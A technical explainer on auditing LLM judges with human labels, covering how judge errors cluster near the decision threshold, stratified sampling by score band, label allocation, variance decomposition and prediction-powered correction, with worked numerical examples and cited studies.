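# Auditing LLM judges: sampling near the decision threshold and stratifying by score

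## What a human audit of an LLM judge measures

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output against written criteria. Developers use judges because human graders are slower and cost more. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research-integrity norms. Two LLM judges graded nearly all of its 21,600 responses, and three human annotators labelled 1,000.

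A human audit of an LLM judge measures how often the judge's verdicts differ from the labels that human reviewers give to a sample of the outputs. Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that the order of two answers can sway a judge that compares them, and that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Running a judge twice is a poor check on it, because a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. The study cites two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

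### From score to verdict

Many judges produce a number, the judge score, before they produce a verdict. The score may be a probability that the output passes or a mark out of ten. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, obtained scores in two ways. They read the probabilities that a Mistral model assigned to each possible judgment as its next piece of text. They asked a Qwen model to write out the probabilities as numbers.

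An output passes if the judge's score is at or above a threshold and fails if it is below. Some evaluations use more than one threshold. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) mapped GPT-5's correctness scores to "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct" with thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, then compared 40 of the judgments with manual labels. With a single threshold at 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same verdict. The auditor still has the exact score for every output before any human reads one, and can use these scores to plan the audit.

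Some LLM judges give a verdict separately from a score, so the verdict may not depend on a score threshold. In *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the contents of personal computers, the judge returns a yes-or-no verdict and a score from 0 to 5. The sample reply in its instructions pairs "yes" with a score of 1. Auditors of such a judge should check that its verdicts follow its scores before they plan a sample around a threshold.

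### False passes and false fails

The human label is the reviewers' own verdict on an output, and a judge error is a judge verdict that differs from it. A false pass is an output that the judge passes but humans fail, and a false fail is the reverse. Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that the judge also fails.

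*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, reports all four combinations of judge and human verdicts on GPT-4o's answers. The judge and humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Its error rate was thus 11.7%, its sensitivity 61.2/72.0, or 85%, and its specificity 27.1/28.0, or 97%. The judge was strict and could mark an answer incorrect for being underspecified when a human rater would accept it.

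A weak judge can have a high overall agreement rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, point out that a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate whenever the model it grades is usually right. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate.

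### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Evaluations commonly report the share of outputs that the judge passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what that figure estimates. On average:

judged pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

The judge's pass rate includes both the good outputs it accepts and the bad ones it wrongly accepts. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values in the worked example, the judge passes 60% of outputs when humans would pass 50%, and 84% when humans would pass 90%. False passes and false fails cancel only when humans would pass 75%. In the statute benchmark, false fails outnumbered false passes, so the judge passed 62.1% of answers while humans passed 72.0%.

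Grading more outputs with the same judge does not reduce the judge's bias. The bias also makes confidence intervals unreliable. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 judged outputs 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, and ordinary 95% intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the crossing point. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found 0% coverage for raw intervals on model win rates where the judge's bias was substantial.

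One remedy is to run the equation backwards:

true pass rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, a judged rate of 60% gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, which is the correct 50%. But sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the denominator approaches zero as the judge approaches guesswork, so small errors in those estimates become large errors in the corrected rate. The rates also may not carry over from one judged model to another. On biology questions, Fiedler found a denominator of 0.09 when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5 7B. In the same case study, correcting both models' results with the same rates gave a confident comparison in the wrong direction.

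Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite a starker case, which they did not rerun. Three judges of web agents had a sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the agents' runs, and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. They recommend auditing the outputs in question directly, by having humans label a random sample in which each output's chance of selection is known. They treat this as the default when there is money for human labels.

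Using human labels to correct a judge's rate is often a poor use of those labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat a plain average of the same number of human labels. Choi and colleagues found an advantage for the judge in 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, under idealised assumptions.

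These measurements treat the human label as correct, which is an approximation. Reviewers' mistakes also shift the measured error rate, as Choi and colleagues show, and adding more labels of the same quality does not remove that shift. Careful audits therefore use several reviewers per output. *SciIntBench* used the majority label from three reviewers. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts and hid the judge's label from them.

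### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 outputs and there is money for 500 human labels. The auditor sorts the outputs by judge score into three bands: clear fails far below the threshold, clear passes far above it, and borderline outputs near it. The table gives the true error rates, which a real auditor would not know.

| Score band | Outputs | Share of outputs | Judge error rate | Judge errors |
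|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fails | 4,500 | 45% | 2% | 90 |
| Borderline | 1,000 | 10% | 40% | 400 |
| Clear passes | 4,500 | 45% | 4% | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 100% | 6.7% | 670 |

Errors among the clear fails are all false fails, and errors among the clear passes are all false passes. The borderline band contains both kinds, at the same 40% rate on either side of the threshold. If the band's outputs also divide evenly between the two sides, the judge makes 380 false passes and 290 false fails. It then passes 50.0% of all outputs, while humans would pass 49.1%. So 6.7% of the verdicts are wrong, but the pass rate is off by only 0.9 points because most of the errors cancel. An audit can estimate either the error rate or the true pass rate, and this example concentrates on the error rate.

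The plainest design is a simple random sample, in which every set of 500 outputs has the same chance of selection. The auditor would expect to find 33 or 34 errors among the 500 and would divide by 500. Any one sample will land somewhat above or below the truth. The standard error measures the typical size of that miss over repeated samples, and for a proportion p estimated from n labels it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

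Here it is √(0.067 × 0.933 / 500), or 1.12 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so an audit that happened to hit 6.7% exactly would report a range of roughly 4.5% to 8.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times the labels. (Strictly, sampling 500 out of a finite 10,000 without repeats trims the figure to 1.09. All calculations on this example, here and later, leave out this finite-population correction.)

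Simple random audits are fairly common. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for neuroimaging analysis, reports a manual check of a random 20% of its judged results. The check confirmed 261 of 272 verdicts, an error rate of 4.0% with a standard error of about 1.2 points by the same formula.

### Strata and weights

Simple random sampling does not use the judge scores. An auditor can instead divide the outputs into groups, called strata, and draw a chosen number at random from each. Strata defined by ranges of judge score are called score bands.

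Auditors who stratify by score often take equal numbers of outputs from each score band. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague queries to vision-language models, checked 50 responses from each 0.2-wide interval of the judge's score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* drew 15 items per model for each type of score and spread them evenly over the judge's output levels. The paper warns that its agreement figures describe the judges on that sample and should not be read as average agreement over the raw benchmark output. The 10,000-output example shows how large the difference between the two can be.

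If the auditor labels 150 clear fails, 200 borderline outputs and 150 clear passes, the expected errors are 3, 80 and 6, a total of 89. Dividing 89 by 500 gives 17.8%, well over twice the true rate, because borderline cases are oversampled. To correct for this, the auditor weights each labelled output by the number of outputs it represents. The sample includes 150 of the 4,500 clear fails, so each has a weight of 30, as does each labelled clear pass. Each labelled borderline output has a weight of 5. The weighted count is 3 × 30 + 80 × 5 + 6 × 30 = 670 errors, or 6.7% of the 10,000 outputs.

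The same calculation, written band by band, is the stratified estimate:

overall error rate = sum over bands of (band's share of outputs × error rate found in the band)

In the example this is 0.45 × 2% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.45 × 4%, which again comes to 6.7%. The shares come from all 10,000 scores, and only the error rates come from the labelled sample.

Liu and colleagues and Choi and colleagues explain why this works for average human outcomes, and the argument also applies to judge errors. If the auditor fixes the number of labels per band in advance, gives every band at least one, and samples at random within each, the estimate is unbiased no matter how unevenly the labels are divided among the bands. The score doesn't need to be an accurate probability either, because a poor score makes the bands less useful without biasing the estimate. Choi and colleagues stratified by the answering model's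 own stated confidence, which was badly miscalibrated, and their audits still recovered the model's accuracy with almost no bias.

### Where the 500 labels should go

Any split of the labels gives the right answer on average, so the auditor can choose one based on precision and what else they want to learn. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proportional allocation, which gives each band labels in proportion to its size. Here that means labelling 225 clear fails, 50 borderline outputs and 225 clear passes. The borderline band would then get a tenth of the labels, although it holds 400 of the 670 errors, about 60%. Ameur and colleagues instead favour a version of Neyman allocation, which shifts labels towards outputs whose human verdict is hard to predict. Applied to judge errors, the same principle would shift labels towards the threshold.

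Extra labels near the threshold have to come from the confident bands, so each label left in those bands represents more outputs. One unexpected error among the clear passes moves the overall estimate by 0.2 percentage points if that band has 225 labels, and by 0.9 points if it has 50. Whether moving the labels is worthwhile depends on how rare errors are far from the threshold, but the auditor has to choose the split before having the labels that would show this.

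## Why judge errors tend to gather near the decision threshold

In the 10,000-output example, we assumed that the judge is wrong on 40% of borderline outputs and on only 2% to 4% of the others. Fairly mild assumptions about how judges score lead to a pattern like this.

The number of errors near the threshold depends on both the error rate there and how many outputs have borderline scores. If the borderline band held 200 outputs instead of 1,000, with the other 800 divided evenly between the confident bands, the judge would make 80 errors inside the borderline band and 294 outside it. The error rate would still be at least ten times higher near the threshold, but most of the errors would be outside the borderline band.

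*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a judge's accuracy varied when only the pass mark changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The same scores gave correct pass-or-fail verdicts on 96.1% of answers with a pass mark of 4, 92.8% with 5, 90.0% with 6 and 91.7% with 7. The correct totals averaged about 5.5, so accuracy was probably lowest at 6 because so many answers were close to that mark.

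### Calibrated scores

Suppose the judge score is calibrated, so that humans would pass a share p of the outputs with score p. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge passes an output at 0.9, and humans would fail 10% of such outputs. It fails an output at 0.2, and humans would pass 20% of those. In general:

chance of judge error = 1 − p at or above the threshold, and p below it

With the threshold at 0.5, the chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. It rises linearly from zero at either end of the scale to 50% at the threshold. The borderline band in the example is consistent with a calibrated judge whose scores there are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, since the chance of error would then range from 30% to 50% and average 40%. The 4% error rate among clear passes corresponds to an average score of 0.96.

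Let g(s) be the share of outputs with score s that humans would pass. The judge's error rate is 1 − g(s) at or above the threshold and g(s) below it. As long as g rises with the score, the error rate on each side is highest at the threshold and falls with distance from it, even if the judge is not fully calibrated.

Poor calibration changes how fast the error rate falls with distance from the threshold. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. Most such models are fine-tuned LLMs. On one set of comparisons, Solar Decide gave its chosen answers an average probability of 90% but was right on only 67% of them. An auditor who trusted those probabilities would expect far too few errors away from the threshold.

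### Noise in the judge's reading of quality

Many judges give marks instead of probabilities, and a model of random noise suits them better. Assume that each output has a true quality and that humans pass it if this quality reaches a fixed cut-off. The judge's score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and its threshold sits at the same cut-off. The judge then errs only when the noise carries the score across the cut-off. For an output at distance d from the cut-off,

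chance of judge error = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% at the cut-off, 16% at a distance of one s and 2% at two s.

Human reviewers misread quality too. If a reviewer's reading has independent noise of the same size, the judge and the reviewer disagree when exactly one of them lands on the wrong side of the threshold. The chance of this is 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or 27%, at a distance of one s from the threshold, and 4% at two s.

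The auditor knows each output's score but not its true quality. If true qualities are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, the first formula also works when d is measured from the judge's score. With reviewer noise of standard deviation h, s becomes √(s² + h²). The table gives the error rates by score.

| Distance of score from cut-off | Judge noise only | Judge and reviewer equally noisy |
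|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 s | 31% | 36% |
| 1 s | 16% | 24% |
| 2 s | 2% | 8% |
| 3 s | 0.1% | 2% |

The assumption of an even spread matters a good deal. If most outputs are good instead, with true quality normally distributed around a mean 2s above the cut-off and a standard deviation of s, humans with no noise of their own would pass 98% of them. A score exactly at the cut-off is then much more likely to come from a good output that the judge scored too low than from a bad one it scored too high, and humans would pass 92% of the outputs with that score. Their pass rate would fall to half only at a score 2s below the cut-off. So the judge makes many more errors just below its threshold than just above it, although its noise is symmetrical.

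### Verdicts that change between runs

Having a judge grade the same output twice reveals some of its noise without human labels. Under the noise model, most verdicts that change between the two gradings should have scores near the threshold.

Small changes to the prompt are more likely to flip verdicts near the threshold. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to comparisons between two answers, such as a sentence claiming that most people prefer one of them. In all but two of the tests, 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each extra 0.1 of probability roughly halved the odds of a flip. They also cite an earlier study of Jev, another decision model, in which reversing the order of the answers flipped 46% of verdicts below 0.6 but only 3 of the 1,293 at 0.9 or above.

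The larger the noise, the farther from the threshold verdicts can flip. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an LLM graded transcripts of oral exams about students' code. It graded 50 of them five more times, and each transcript's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Under the noise model, a transcript whose average score is 1.7 points above the pass mark would fail on 16% of runs, and one 3.4 points above it would fail on 2%. Scores across students had a standard deviation of 9 to 13 points, so a rerun would leave most verdicts unchanged unless many students scored near the pass mark.

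Using a single value of s for every transcript is a simplification. The median transcript's five scores in *Explain Your Code* spanned only 1 point, whereas normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 would typically spread five scores over about 4 points. A few transcripts seem to account for most of the noise, and their verdicts could flip even when their scores are further from the threshold. To allow for such differences, *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) estimates a separate score variance for each output and allocates more of the repeat runs to the noisier ones.

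Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times with fixed model versions and the sampling temperature at zero, which should remove most randomness. On Arena-Hard, where the judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of items on average. On the items where its verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which implies that only about one item in eight ever changed. Ayyagari calls these items close calls but identifies them by their changed verdicts. The result therefore shows that verdict changes cluster on a minority of items, but not whether those items would score near a threshold.

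*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) connects flips to scores more directly. Two OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and also scored every answer separately out of ten. In a comparison, the threshold corresponds to a score difference of zero, and pairs with almost equal average scores often had high flip rates. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their pair, although around 30% of pairs never flipped. The study is small, and it deliberately used closely matched answers, so flips are probably rarer in ordinary evaluations.

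When two runs give different verdicts on the same output, at least one verdict is wrong. The average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which pairs of runs disagree. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, that minimum is about 2.5%.

A judge can score consistently and still make large errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open-weight judges each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, and the other 92.3%. Their scores averaged 23 and 9.5 points above those of nine human raters, respectively, and their correlations with the human scores were only 0.28 and 0.34. For an audit, s should include mistakes the judge repeats on every run, so an auditor who estimates s from reruns will usually make the error-prone zone too narrow.

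### Thresholds away from 0.5

Errors peak symmetrically around the threshold only if humans pass about half of the outputs there. Developers often choose a threshold where the human pass rate is not close to half. For example, if the score is calibrated and a false pass is four times as bad as a false fail, a threshold of 0.8 minimises expected loss, because at that score a 20% risk of a false pass balances an 80% risk of a false fail.

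Such a judge fails an output with a score of 0.79, although humans would pass it 79% of the time. It passes an output with a score of 0.81 and is wrong only 19% of the time.

| Judge score | Verdict | Chance of error | Variance of the error indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Fail | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | Fail | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.79 | Fail | 79% | 0.17 |
| 0.81 | Pass | 19% | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | Pass | 5% | 0.05 |

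If 10,000 calibrated scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this judge would wrongly fail 3,200 outputs and wrongly pass 200. With a threshold of 0.5, it would make 1,250 errors of each kind.

The last column of the table matters most for precision. The error indicator equals 1 when a verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, so if e is the chance of error, the indicator's variance is e(1 − e). Since e is either p or 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p) on both sides of any threshold, and it peaks where p is 0.5. An auditor who knows that 79% of the verdicts in a group are wrong is therefore less uncertain about each verdict than one who knows that half are wrong.

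With a threshold of 0.8, the verdicts whose correctness is hardest to predict are for outputs scoring around 0.5, well below the cutoff for a pass. Extra labels around 0.8 would find many errors, but they would improve the precision of the estimated overall error rate less than extra labels around 0.5. The difference is fairly modest here, because the standard deviation of the error indicator is 0.40 at a score of 0.8 and 0.50 at its peak. It is larger for more extreme thresholds, such as 0.95, where the standard deviation is only 0.22.

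For an uncalibrated score, the peak is at the score where humans would pass half of the outputs. In the earlier example where most outputs were good, that score was 2s below the threshold.

### Why a band should end at the threshold

At a threshold of 0.8, the error rate drops abruptly from about 80% to about 20%, so a score band that straddles the threshold mixes outputs with very different error rates. If calibrated scores lie evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, the judge is wrong on 75% of the outputs below 0.8 and 15% of those above it. Treated as a single band, these outputs have an error rate of 45% and a variance of 0.248. Splitting the band at 0.8 reduces the average variance within each half to 0.158, a drop of 36%. Score bands should therefore have an edge at the threshold.

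A stratum edge at the decision threshold separates false passes from false fails. It also makes judge errors and human labels interchangeable in the variance calculation, which makes it simpler to decide how to divide the labels among strata. It does not always improve the estimate of the error rate. In the 10,000-output example, the borderline band has a 40% error rate on both sides of the threshold, so dividing it there does not improve that estimate.

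To see why, let Y be 1 if humans pass an output and 0 if they fail it, and let E be 1 if the judge errs and 0 otherwise. In a band entirely below the threshold, the judge fails everything, so it errs exactly when humans pass the output. In a band entirely at or above the threshold, it errs exactly when humans fail the output:

- below the threshold, E = Y
- at or above the threshold, E = 1 − Y

Subtracting a variable from 1 reverses it without changing its spread. In both cases, therefore,

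Var(E) = Var(Y) = q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the band's outputs that humans would pass.

The same equality extends to the overall estimates. The variance of a stratified estimate is

sum over bands of (band's share of outputs)² × (variance inside the band) / (labels in the band)

Each term is the same for the judge's error rate and the human pass rate. So for any given division of the labels between bands, the two estimates have the same standard error, and the same division is best for both. Liu et al. and Choi et al. studied audits that estimate average human outcomes. When those outcomes are pass-or-fail labels, their results on dividing labels between bands also apply to judge error rates.

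The equality does not hold in a simple random sample. With 500 labels in the 10,000-output example, the standard error is 1.12 percentage points for the error rate and 2.24 for the human pass rate. It also fails in a band that spans the threshold. Between 0.7 and 0.9 in the calibrated case, humans pass 80% of outputs, so the human labels have a variance of 0.16, but the variance of the errors is 0.248. The derivation also requires a binary human label and a verdict that always follows from the score. A judge like the one in *HippoCamp*, which returns its verdict and score separately, may not meet the second condition.

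### Biases that affect confident verdicts

In the noise model, a judge's mistakes are random, but many biases shift the scores of a particular kind of output in the same direction. If a judge adds 0.3 for polished writing, a weak answer that deserves 0.45 scores 0.75 and looks like a fairly safe pass.

The two tests that Lukassen and colleagues set apart from the others show how large such effects can be. In one, GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better of two answers in an emotional tone. Accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for the typical decision model and from 97% to 30% for the typical LLM judge from 2026. In the other, the better answer included an invented citation. Both cues flipped even the decision models' confident verdicts. The emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

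Padding the better answer also lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers, so an auditor cannot assume that a known bias has the same direction in a newer judge. When the better answer kept its correct conclusion but contained faulty reasoning, the 2026 judges missed the flaw in 2 to 10 more cases per 100 than chance would explain.

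Cues can also move outputs between score bands without changing any verdict. In four of the tests, including those for answer order and claimed popularity, 19% to 24% of prompts moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. The stratified estimate stays unbiased, but each band becomes more mixed, which reduces the gain from stratifying. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that LLM judges usually repeat a decision model's most confident mistakes, so a second judge may not catch the resulting errors.

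### Misplaced cut-offs

A judge can rank outputs well and still be too lenient or too strict. Suppose a judge's scores are 20 points above human marks on a 100-point scale, with noise of 10 points, and both use a pass mark of 60. If scores are evenly spread, humans would fail 98% of the outputs that the judge scores at 60, 84% of those at 70 and 50% of those at 80. Just below 60, the judge is wrong only about 2% of the time. Almost all the errors are therefore above the threshold, and the verdicts are least predictable at 80. An auditor who sampled only a narrow band around 60 would miss many of the errors.

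The judge in Zhu's study had this kind of lopsided error. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Its totals were therefore rarely too low, and nearly all of its wrong pass-or-fail verdicts should be false passes.

A judge can correlate well with human scores and still have a misplaced cut-off. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that two judges with equally good correlations differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, so no single pass mark would suit both. Averaging repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate. Adjusting the scores with 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that this method can correct. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, so the right cut-off can also change later.

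### Coarse and clumped scores

Distance from the threshold means little when most outputs share one or two scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. Answers to the same prompt that were similar in quality tied 67% of the time. Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, Ayyagari found an average score of 9.58 out of 10.

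Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 outputs score exactly 9 out of 10 and the judge is wrong on 8% of them. The auditor cannot use the score to narrow down which of the 7,000 contain the 560 errors. If the pass mark is 9, all 7,000 fall in the band immediately above the threshold, which then holds most of the outputs and has a low error rate. If the pass mark is 7, the same outputs and their 560 errors fall in a high-confidence band. Raising the pass mark from 9 to 10 would change 7,000 verdicts from pass to fail.

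A judge can sometimes tell two outputs apart even when it gives them the same score. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to directly compare pairs of answers that had tied on score although the reference labels favoured one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. An auditor can therefore try to get a finer score before drawing the bands, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible replies or by asking it to state a probability. In Landesberg's comparisons, the stated probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.12, against 0.27 for the reply probabilities. If the scores still clump, the auditor can divide the largest group by something other than score, such as task type or answer length.

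## The case for sampling every score band in proportion to its size

Under proportional allocation, every output has the same chance of getting a human label. In the 10,000-output example, the auditor labels one output in 20 from each band, so the borderline band always gets 50 labels. A simple random sample of 500 also takes one output in 20 overall, but the number from each band varies by chance. One sample might contain 40 borderline outputs and another 60. The second would have about seven more errors, because the judge is wrong on 40% of borderline outputs and only 3% of the rest. Its estimated error rate would therefore be 1.5 percentage points higher.

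Proportional allocation removes this source of error without requiring the auditor to know where the judge goes wrong. The error rate is also simple to estimate. Each label represents 20 outputs, so the estimate is the number of errors found divided by 500.

### How much variance stratifying removes

The variance of the error indicator over all outputs is the sum of two parts:

- within bands: the sum over bands of (share of outputs × variance inside the band)
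- between bands: the sum over bands of (share of outputs × (band's error rate − overall error rate)²)

In a simple random sample of n labels, the variance of the estimated error rate is the sum of the within-band and between-band parts, divided by n. The stratified formula given earlier multiplies each band's squared share by the variance within the band, divides by the band's number of labels, and adds the results across bands. Under proportional allocation, each band's number of labels is n times its share, so one factor of the share cancels. The variance is then only the within-band part divided by n.

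| Score band | Within-band part | Between-band part |
|---|---|---|
| Clear fails | 0.0088 | 0.0010 |
| Borderline | 0.0240 | 0.0111 |
| Clear passes | 0.0173 | 0.0003 |
| All | 0.0501 | 0.0124 |

The two parts add up to 0.0625, which is 0.067 × 0.933. Stratifying removes a fifth of this variance, so the standard error falls from 1.12 percentage points to √(0.0501/500), or 1.00 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 624 labels to reach the same standard error.

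*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) derives the same result for the accuracy of a classifier. The between-band part is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. Proportional stratification therefore does at least as well as simple random sampling when every band holds many outputs, though it can do slightly worse when bands are very small. It gains nothing if the error rate is the same in every band.

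This guarantee holds even if the auditor is wrong about how often the judge errs. Suppose the judge is wrong on 8% of clear passes instead of the expected 4%. The standard error rises to 1.15 points, which is still below the 1.25 points for a simple random sample.

The gain is much larger for the human pass rate. In the example, its standard error falls from 2.24 points to 1.01, an 80% cut in variance. Humans pass 2% of the clear fails and 96% of the clear passes, so most of the variation in human labels lies between the bands. The judge's error rates in those two bands differ by only two points, so evidence about the gain for the pass rate does not carry over directly to the error rate, or the reverse.

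### Evidence from replayed evaluations

Liu and colleagues measured the gain using automatic scores from real evaluations. They took data that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those each sampling procedure selected. They compared the estimate with the average over all the labels, using mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. For an unbiased estimate, the MSE equals the variance. They could calculate it exactly for fixed sampling plans because they had every label.

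| Pool | Size | Human outcome | Labels in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 pairs of answers | Share of votes for one answer | 162 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 pairs | Win, tie or loss for a GPT-4-family answer | 717 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 pairs | Preference for the first answer | 504 |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | 250 per system |

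The main tests had a budget of a quarter of the pool and used ten score bands of equal size. Where the data had natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four task types, each group had its own ten bands. Mistral and Qwen judges scored the first three pools, and AttributedQA came with scores from an automatic checker called AutoAIS. On Chatbot Arena, the study also estimated how much better GPT-4 did against one family of opponents than against another. With this added target, the preference data had eight combinations of target and judge.

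Without score bands, the MSE was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on those eight, and up to 2.96 times as high on AttributedQA. When labels cover only a small part of the pool, a ratio of 1.62 means the auditor would need about 62% more labels for the same precision. The comparison samples already came from the natural groups in proportion to their size, so these gains are due to the scores alone.

The ratios also measure how informative the scores were. By the decomposition above, a ratio of 1.07 means about 7% of the variance lay between the score bands, and 2.96 means about 66% did. Qwen's scores gave a larger gain than Mistral's on all four preference targets.

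To check that the gain came from the information in the scores, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores within each group and rebuilt the bands, 100 times for each combination. The average MSE was within 0.2% of its value without score bands. Giving every output the same score and breaking ties at random had the same result. An auditor whose judge scores are useless therefore loses almost nothing by stratifying on them.

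Ten bands also reduced the MSE with labels for only 5% of the pool instead of a quarter, by 6% to 36% on the preference data and by 32% to 66% on AttributedQA.

These figures are all for average human outcomes, and the gain will often be smaller for the error rate of a fairly accurate judge, as it is in the 10,000-output example. Kumar and Raj's tests are closer to that case, because they estimated the accuracy of three conventional classifiers. On a large set of news articles, the number of labels needed for an average error of one percentage point fell 23%, from 284 to 218. On their other two datasets, it fell by about 12.5% and 16%.

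Larger gains are possible when scores predict errors well. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that stratified sampling and score-based corrections could make accuracy estimates ten times as precise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but the gains on a set of car photographs were modest. Proportional allocation was reliable across the paper's datasets.

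### Correcting the estimate after labelling

An auditor can also use the scores after the labels are in. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the average score over the whole pool, which is precise but may be biased. It then adds the average gap between human labels and scores in the labelled sample, which estimates that bias. A more general version is

corrected estimate = average human label in the sample + b × (average score in the pool − average score in the sample)

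Suppose humans passed 52% of a sample whose scores averaged 0.55, while scores in the whole pool average 0.53. The sample happens to contain slightly better outputs than the pool, so its pass rate is probably too high. The original form of PPI sets b = 1, which lowers the estimate to 50%, whereas setting b = 0 ignores the scores and leaves it at 52%. A later version, PPI++, chooses b from the labelled data to minimise the estimate's variance. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the best b is the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. To correct an error rate this way, the auditor would replace the score with a predicted chance of error.

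Correction and stratification largely fix the same problem, which is that a sample's scores can differ by chance from the pool's. On the preference data in the study by Liu and colleagues, a linear correction alone reduced the MSE by about 6% to 38%, and ten score bands alone reduced it by 7% to 38%. If an auditor has already labelled a simple random sample and can't go back and stratify it, a correction can still recover most of the benefit.

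Once the bands are narrow, the sample has almost the same mix of scores as the pool, so a correction has little left to adjust. The table shows this effect for calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, assuming a threshold of 0.5, bands of equal width and 500 labels. The last column shows how much of the remaining variance of the pass rate a perfect linear correction could remove.

| Bands | Standard error, human pass rate | Standard error, judge error rate | Left for a correction |
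|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 points | 1.94 points | 33% |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0.5% |

Liu and colleagues found something similar in real data. They used the complete human labels to find the best value of b for each of the ten bands, which no auditor could do in practice. Even these values reduced the MSE by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. When they estimated one b per natural group from the sampled labels, the change in MSE ranged from a 3% reduction to a 1% increase. Estimating b separately for every band raised the MSE on the preference data by 3% to 9%, because each band had too few labels for a good estimate. Curved corrections did no better with ten bands, lowering the MSE by at most 1% and raising it by as much as 3%.

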